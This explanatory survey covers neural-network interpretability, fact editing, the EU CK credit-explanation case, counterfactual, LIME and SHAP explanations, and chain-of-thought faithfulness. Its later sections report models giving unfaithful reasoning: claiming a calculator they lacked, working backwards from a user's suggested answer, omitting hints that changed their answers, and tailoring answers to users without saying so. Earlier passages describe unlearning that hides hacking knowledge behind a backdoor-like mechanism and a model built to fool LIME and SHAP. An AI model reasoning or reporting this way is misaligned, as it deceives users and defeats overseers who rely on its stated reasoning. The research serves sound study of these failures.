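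Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that extra text would dilute this average and cause mistakes. They then made the model fail by lengthening the list.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A readable model lost almost no accuracy on the COMPAS data, but this method would make it infeasible to build a language model as capable as today's.

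### Cammarata's case that networks are already readable

Much of this effort rests on the assumption that ordinary neurons are hopeless to interpret. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged that assumption in a 26,000-word essay, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports. He had helped to establish the older view while working at OpenAI. The essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that the network's own neurons are the right parts to study. If so, researchers would not need a stand-in and would lose nothing in rebuilding the activations.

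The early evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its most famous neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. He has also changed his mind about a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They had concluded that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. But no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

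The V shape could be the true explanation, but a clever observer can usually find something that two groups of pictures have in common. To test this explanation, researchers could show the network V shapes that are not part of a cat or a car, along with cats and cars whose V is covered, and see how the neuron responds.

Cammarata's best evidence about vision comes from retraining InceptionV1, a network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. He added improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the size and training data the same. He judges 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons in the new version to be easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. If a shortage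 of neurons caused superposition, those neurons should have mixed unrelated things together instead.

He and his colleagues made a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can activate in a positive or negative direction, and they count each direction, or pole, separately.

| Share of poles | Judgement |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
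| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2% to 4% | not yet understood |

A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures measure different things. The older project studied GPT-2, a much weaker model, and scored a written explanation of a neuron by how well another language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Having "one main job" is a looser standard, and the result depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the weaker responses as extensions of the main job, but a stricter judge could call them separate jobs.

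He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new roles that develop from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who saw only its final state, but a person who knows its history can see the connection, much as a programmer can make sense of an odd function by reading its earlier versions.

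Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentages too literally. He also has a commercial interest in it, because his employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

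### What other researchers found

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published on November 10, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few groups for each token. When the researchers switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, the model's loss (a measure of how far off its predictions are) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron tested. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

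Predictions like these are much better evidence than a label that merely sounds right, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" will rule out nearly all of it, even if the neuron responds only to Colorado's weather. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their descriptions are more precise for strong activations than for weak ones.

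*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by an outside group, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting the neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing all the neurons the largest model needs for one token would take nearly three million words.

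inneratom-ai also found that the original figure was flattering. Goodfire had left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and a better way of choosing them reduces this to 12%. In two other models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't yet checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model, and its test of the 90% estimate is still to come.

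Outside Goodfire, the research lab Transluce had come to a similar view of neurons before the essay appeared. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as small as circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's features. They also repeated the test with cities, states and capitals and found small groups of neurons that carry out the separate steps.

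*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automatic description based only on what activates the neuron didn't mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

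Others think Cammarata's essay promises too much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the adding network, called it interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC, whose group could only partly explain a network with 432 weights, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

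Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they concern different kinds of understanding. ARC wants to calculate a network's accuracy from an explanation of the network, so a list of readable neurons is only a beginning. Potts's comment was fair in October but is less fair now, because Tigges and colleagues have published tests that could have failed, and Shone and Dunlap obtained compatible results on a different model. The claim that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures is increasingly hard to defend.

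### From labels to predictions

A person who has labelled every neuron still has to find out how the neurons work together. This kind of task was already hard in the expert system XCON, even though people could read its rules. Qwen3-32B has more than 250 times as many neurons as XCON had rules, and its neurons interact through additions and multiplications of varying strength. The Dallas graph explains one such interaction well, but in 2025 researchers could do this for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they tried only prompts that were short enough.

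Knowing how the parts combined on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that researchers can predict what the model will do on the next. Researchers correctly predicted that swapping Texas for California would produce the answer "Sacramento", and others used the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model to predict that the model would fail on longer lists. But each prediction concerned a narrow task that the researchers had chosen in advance. Nobody has used neuron labels to predict how a large model will act across a broad range of unfamiliar situations.

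Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire by recalling that people began this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. A neuron's description is based on the texts on which somebody observed it. If the neuron has a second function that appears only in a situation missing from those texts, the description will leave it out, just as the bank's records left out the millionaire.

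Labels can be useful even when they are far from complete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training. The auditor could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, much as a programmer compares two versions of a file to see what changed.

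### Patching a fact

Early work suggested that researchers could patch a fact in a language model much as a programmer patches a faulty line. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) prompted a model for facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and added noise to the activations for the words "Space Needle" so that it could no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring them at certain middle layers brought the answer back, so they concluded that the model retrieved the fact there.

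Their editing method, ROME, treats a layer's weights as a lookup table. The subject produces a list of numbers k, the key, and the layer responds with another list, v. To make it respond with v* instead, the simplest change is

new weights = old weights + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

The added part is a grid of numbers that turns k into the missing difference, v* − v. For a different subject with key j, the output changes by (j · k)/(k · k) times the same difference. If the two keys are at right angles, this is zero, and the other subject is unaffected. If they are equally long and 72 degrees apart, like neighbouring concepts on the circle, the other subject's output changes by 31% of the difference. ROME uses statistics about typical keys to reduce these side effects. Such an edit could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, often even when the question was rephrased.

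Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the natural conclusion that the edits worked because the researchers had found the right place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they located many facts by the same noise-and-restore procedure, edited each fact at various layers, and found almost no relationship between where a fact seemed to be and where editing it worked best. Some layers were better to edit than others, but they were much the same layers for every fact, and knowing where a particular fact seemed to be barely helped predict which layers would work.

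This can happen because all the layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. A programmer could similarly leave a faulty line alone and correct its result later in the program, but the success of that fix would not be evidence that she understood the fault.

Later work found that locating a fact in a model can help with editing it if the method identifies what the model's parts do. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared editing parts that merely affect the answer with editing parts that look up the fact, such as the layers that retrieve an athlete's sport from the athlete's name. Edits confined to the lookup parts held up better when the question took a different form, had fewer side effects and were harder to undo by retraining. The negative result of Hase and colleagues therefore counts against one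 way of locating facts, but doesn't show that understanding a model is useless for editing it.

Shone and Dunlap add another reason why single edits are difficult. A model recalls a fact through several paths, so changing one neuron is usually not enough to make it get the fact wrong. The neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can read them, but a patch would have to address every path.

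If a programmer changes the capital of a country in a database, every program that looks it up will use the new value. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits to a model carry over in this way. For instance, after an edit that gives someone a new child, the model should also name that child as a sibling of the person's other children. The editing methods often changed the target fact but not the facts that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. The swap from Texas to California avoided this problem because it lasted for only one run.

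Removing knowledge from a model is harder to check than adding it. Developers may want to remove a model's knowledge of how to carry out cyberattacks, and several groups have released models trained to do badly on a set of questions about hacking. Shone and Dunlap examined such models neuron by neuron. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In some cases, the training seems to have installed something like a backdoor, a mechanism that responds to the subject of hacking by making the answer worse while the facts stay in the weights. Someone who could only ask the model questions might see the low score and conclude that the knowledge was gone.

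## Explaining a refused phone contract from inputs and outputs

Shone and Dunlap could compare a model's neurons before and after training, but the people a model makes decisions about often see only a single output. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract worth €10 a month to a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK could not make sense of the refusal because her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out.

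Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score, according to the data-law site datenrecht.ch. Equal weights explain very little on their own. If an agency averages ratings from 0 to 10 for a person's age and district, that person still needs to know how many points their district gets and how many points are enough for a contract.

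CK then asked a court in Vienna to enforce that decision. According to the banking-law centre CDBF, the court thought she should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula and the concrete values involved. It asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required.

### What the court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. People need this information to exercise their rights to state their point of view and to contest the decision.

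A formula or a detailed description of every step is not a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that a complicated process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. But the company doesn't have to disclose the whole algorithm, and should look for simple ways to convey its criteria, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*.

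In effect, the court rejected both the source code and the trace as explanations. This makes sense for a neural network, because its weights and activations would mean almost nothing to a customer. The court wants something closer to the reasons that MYCIN gave doctors, but a company that uses a learned model has to work out those reasons after the decision.

The court also said that one appropriate way to do this could be to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

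If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access in such cases.

The duty fell on the credit agency, although the phone operator had refused CK a contract. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court had held that a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily enough. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the court ruled this way partly because the agency is best placed to explain the score.

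### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms.

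It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but in July the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so on a plain reading it already applies. However, the rules that define high-risk systems are in that chapter, and a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until they take effect. The same amendment largely exempts high-risk systems already in use by the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

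Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR. A revised consumer credit directive also gives borrowers a right to an explanation, under rules that apply from November 20, 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that this right requires only that automated processing was involved, whereas the GDPR covers decisions based solely on it. The GDPR may also change, as Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators were still considering amendments in August.

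### Two true explanations of one refusal

The court's suggestion about different data closely matches an idea from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the decision. Wachter and her co-authors wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. A company can produce a counterfactual explanation without revealing or even understanding its model.

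Suppose a lender accepts anyone who scores at least 4, where

score = 2 × income in ten thousands − 3 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, and the lender refuses her. She would have scored 7 − 3 = 4 with an income of 35,000, or 6 with no missed payments. Either change would have been enough for the lender to accept her, so the refusal has two true explanations.

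Knowing about her income is more useful if she wants to be accepted later, because she may be able to earn more but can't undo a payment she missed. But if the missed payment was somebody else's and was recorded as hers by mistake, she needs to know about it so that she can contest the refusal. If the lender mentions only her income, she might look for a second job instead of getting the record corrected.

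Wachter and her co-authors choose between such explanations by looking for the smallest change. Their method searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ × (score of x′ − target score)² + distance between x and x′

where x is the real applicant. It increases λ until the altered score is close enough to the target. To compare changes in different units, it divides each one by how much that input typically varies (the median distance from the median). If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and missed payments by 1, the higher income is at a distance of 0.5 and the clean record at a distance of 1, so the method reports the income. If incomes typically vary by only 4,000, the higher income is at a distance of 1.25, and the method reports the missed payment. The applicant and the lender's formula are the same in both cases.

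Even together, the two explanations reveal little about the rest of the model. A second lender might accept anyone with an income of at least 35,000, and also anyone with an income of at least 30,000 and no missed payments. It would refuse the same applicant and could give her the same two explanations.

| Income, missed payments | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000, one | refuse (score 3) | refuse |
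| 35,000, one | accept (score 4) | accept |
| 30,000, none | accept (score 6) | accept |
| 20,000, none | accept (score 4) | refuse |
| 35,000, two | refuse (score 1) | accept |

If the applicant raises her income to 35,000 but misses another payment, the second lender will accept her and the first will not. She could not have learned this from the explanations. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that people have to accept counterfactuals on authority, because they can decide whether to act on one but cannot examine it.

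A counterfactual can be good evidence of what a model uses. When Wachter and her co-authors applied their method to a model that predicted law students' grades, some of the counterfactuals changed a student's race, which showed that the model relied on it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, because a change to something else may have been smaller.

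The one-unit loan network has the same problem. It refuses an applicant with an income of 40 (in thousands) and one missed payment, and it would have accepted her with no missed payments or with an income of 1,030. The second explanation would reveal the flaw to anyone who read it, but a method that looks for the smallest change would almost certainly report only the missed payment.

### Sharing out the blame with LIME and SHAP

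Other methods give each input a number that represents how much it contributed to the result. The best known are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both can work with access only to the model's inputs and outputs.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies most like the applicant more heavily, and reports that linear model's weights. For the first lender's score, it would find the weights 2 and −3 exactly, because the score is linear. For a more complicated model, the weights it reports depend on which copies count as similar. TREPAN's trees are meant to imitate a whole network, whereas LIME's linear model only has to be accurate near one case. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial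 Intelligence* describes such approximations as accurate only for a "slice" of the model.

That can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture LIME picked out, only three still did, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The test involved a single flaw that was easy to recognise in a picture, so it doesn't show how well people would spot a subtler one in a table of credit data.

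SHAP compares the applicant with a reference and divides the difference in score among the inputs. It does this with a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The first lender's applicant scored 3, and SHAP's explanation of her score depends on the reference.

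| Reference applicant | Reference score | Difference | Due to income | Due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, no missed payments | 8 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| 50,000, one missed payment | 7 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Her missed payment contributes more to the refusal than her income does when she is compared with the first reference applicant, but her income accounts for all of it when she is compared with the second. Practical versions of SHAP usually average over a sample of people, so somebody has to choose the sample.

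When inputs interact, the contribution of each one also depends on the order in which SHAP changes them. Suppose SHAP explains the lender's yes-or-no decision instead of the score, starting from someone with an income of 40,000 and no missed payments. Lowering the income to 30,000 doesn't lead to a refusal, and neither does adding a missed payment. Whichever change comes second tips the decision. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each input half the blame. It would give exactly the same explanation for the second lender, whose rule is different. (With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so SHAP usually has to estimate the average.)

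Such methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, by checking whether they picked out the same inputs, in the same order and with the same sign. On a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods ranked the words very differently. The data scientists generally settled conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

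Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME's weights show how the score would respond to a small change, while SHAP's numbers show how the applicant differs from a reference, and both can be correct. But a customer who receives one list of numbers cannot tell that another method would have given a different list. A company explaining a refusal could try several methods and send the explanation least likely to cause a complaint.

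A company could also build its model to fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods test the model on artificial applicants, many of them unlike real ones, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can detect these applicants and treat them differently. Using the COMPAS data, they built a model that judged real people by race alone but ignored race for artificial ones. The explanations then often pointed to an irrelevant input instead of race.

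According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision about someone was wrong, because they only describe what the model does. If an agency's model wrongly treats everyone in a district as a bad risk, a perfectly faithful explanation will show that the district lowered the customer's score. It gives a reason without a justification, as MYCIN did with tetracycline, so the customer has to work out for herself what is wrong with it.

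### What 3,000 tests can establish

Somebody who can choose many inputs and see the outputs can learn things that no single customer could. Suppose a tester runs a model on 3,000 randomly chosen applications, checks each decision and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests would be just under 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That rate could still mean 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate limit, so lowering it to 0.001% would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

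The result applies only to inputs like those tested. If one applicant in 100,000 has a missed payment and an income above a million dollars, 3,000 random applications have only a 3% chance of including such a person. The tests would probably miss the flaw in the one-unit loan network. The calculated limit would still be correct, because the flaw rarely matters for ordinary applicants, but the flaw would matter a great deal to a bank whose customers are millionaires. The limit also gives no protection against people who deliberately look for failures, since they don't choose their inputs at random.

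The tester also needs to know what the right decision would have been. That is easy for a program that returns the larger of two numbers, but nobody finds out whether the people a credit model refused would have paid.

All these limits apply to programs too, because the calculation takes no account of how the system works. Suppose a programmer writes a line that approves anyone whose income is exactly 77,777. Random tests would be very unlikely to find it. But someone who reads the code will see the line and can test that income directly. She can also make sure her tests reach every branch of the program. Someone who looks at the weights of a large network usually can't tell from them which inputs to try.

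### The case for giving auditors more access

Some faults are practically impossible to find through black-box access, however many inputs an auditor tries. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors of powerful AI systems should often have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

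Auditors can use a model's weights in several ways even though nobody can read them. From the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model briefly to see whether an ability it appears to lack comes back. This matters because training can hide knowledge without removing it, as Shone and Dunlap found in models that were supposed to have no knowledge of hacking.

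Information about development can be just as useful, as it was to the inspectors who investigated the 2011 visa lottery. An auditor also needs records of the decisions themselves because, as Mittelstadt points out, nobody can compute an explanation afterwards if the operator hasn't kept the right data. In CK's case, that would mean the data the agency held about her at the time and the version of the scoring model it used.

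Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted interface or at a secure site on the developer's premises, under legal obligations like those of auditors in other industries. The Court of Justice reached a similar compromise on trade secrets when it let an authority or a court see information that the customer might not get to see. With these safeguards, the objection is more about the cost of audits than about secrecy, at least for systems that can do serious harm. A thorough audit of a small lender's scoring model might cost more than it is worth.

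### Contesting one decision or the whole system

Wachter and her co-authors thought people could understand and contest decisions without knowing how a model works inside. Pamuk thinks counterfactuals give people power over their own results only by giving the decision-maker more power over those people. Her main example is child protection. Agencies in some places use algorithms, such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to estimate whether a child is at risk of harm at home. If such a system gave counterfactual explanations, parents might learn that they would have to stop drinking or move house to keep their child. They would have little choice but to comply, even if they could not see how the change would make the child safer.

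She adds that counterfactuals make the result the individual's responsibility. They take the system's standards as given and show how the individual could meet them. Most methods report only one or a few of the possible changes, so whoever designs the method also influences what people do with their lives.

Pamuk doesn't think full technical transparency would solve this, because only experts could use it, many of them from private companies, and the public can't hold those experts to account. She wants officials to justify the system as a whole, in language the public can understand and by standards people have settled politically. Kroll has similar doubts about explaining individual decisions.

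In one of Pamuk's cases, the US State Department announced in March 2025 that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. It revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, without showing the students any evidence. A student given a counterfactual explanation might learn that she would have kept her visa if she hadn't published a certain post. She could then reply that the post was a joke, or that somebody else wrote it. But she wouldn't learn how often the tool is wrong, and the explanation wouldn't show that a government should revoke visas this way.

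CK's case shows the opposite problem. She had a good credit score and wanted to know why an operator had still refused her a €10 contract. Even an excellent public justification of Dun & Bradstreet's methods would not have shown her whether the agency had, for example, mixed up her file with someone else's. For that she needed to know which data it had used about her and how. Explaining individual decisions can therefore help hold an agency to account, as well as justifying the whole system. CK's claim also affected more people than her, because the ruling binds other courts in the EU that face the same question.

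Pamuk is right, however, that individual explanations are a poor way to find faults in a system. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. If an agency's scores were unfair to a whole district, each customer there might receive a true explanation that looked reasonable on its own. Finding the pattern would require comparing many people's scores with what they later did, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

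## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does this with an attribution graph, like the one that shows how the same model gets from Dallas to Austin. They found two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimates the size of the sum. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other set handles only the last digits, and its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither set determines the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

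The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method schools teach, but the graph shows no steps like these.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that didn't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict that the year of publication is 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore does what its label describes, even though the model's explanation of how it adds omits it.

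Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and it learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights until its sums were right. Training did nothing to make its explanations match its method. Attribution graphs miss part of what a model does, so the model could also have a carrying step that this graph doesn't show, but the steps it does show are enough to produce the answer.

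### A trace and a text that looks like one

Many language models now write out steps before they answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought, and they call models trained to write a lot of it reasoning models. A chain of thought looks like a program's trace. MYCIN's history tree, for example, was a trace that listed each rule as the program tried it, so it matched what the program did unless the recording code had a fault.

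The equivalent record for a language model is its activations. Its written reasoning is output that the model generates one token at a time, like the answer. Reasoning written before the answer may influence it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Claude's account of carrying the 1 could not have influenced its answer, because it came afterwards. Reading the reasoning is not enough to tell whether it accurately describes how the model produced the answer.

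Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one run it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of anything except a guess.

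In another run, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The real value, in radians, is about 0.755. The model had worked backwards from 4, although the text reads like a calculation that leads to 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the reasoning led to the new number. In the square root problem, the model found the right root whatever the user suggested.

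The researchers already suspected what they would find in these examples, so the results don't show that people could detect unfaithful reasoning in an ordinary conversation. Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

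### Planting a hint in the question

Most tests of faithfulness use only a model's text. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused it to switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023, before reasoning models were common. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for that answer without mentioning the pattern.

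In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions given to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that included it.

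In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model judged whether their reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint said | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
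| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The average rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate well.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a more lenient check, which accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes" and referred unclear cases to three other models. This check raised the rate for the professor's hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So in many cases the reasoning seems to have mentioned the professor but given other grounds for the answer. Differences in judging may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's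 test and only 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two tests.

People who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint acknowledged. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers.

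### Hints that arrive by email

An AI agent that reads its user's email may pick up influences that nobody has spelled out, which are harder to notice than a professor's opinion placed next to the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied such influences in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*. They tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions people disagree about, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees.

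Each prompt also revealed the user's leanings, for example that he was conservative. Some prompts summarised them, while others included raw material, such as his browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of his mailbox. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. They also set a stricter standard than most earlier tests by requiring the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just mention his views.

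Suppose half of a model's answers follow the user's leanings, and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those. The share of all answers that follow his leanings without saying so is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3

All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the leanings, and less often when the information came from a tool result than from the user's message. The wording was identical in both places, so the difference came from where the information appeared. This gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points.

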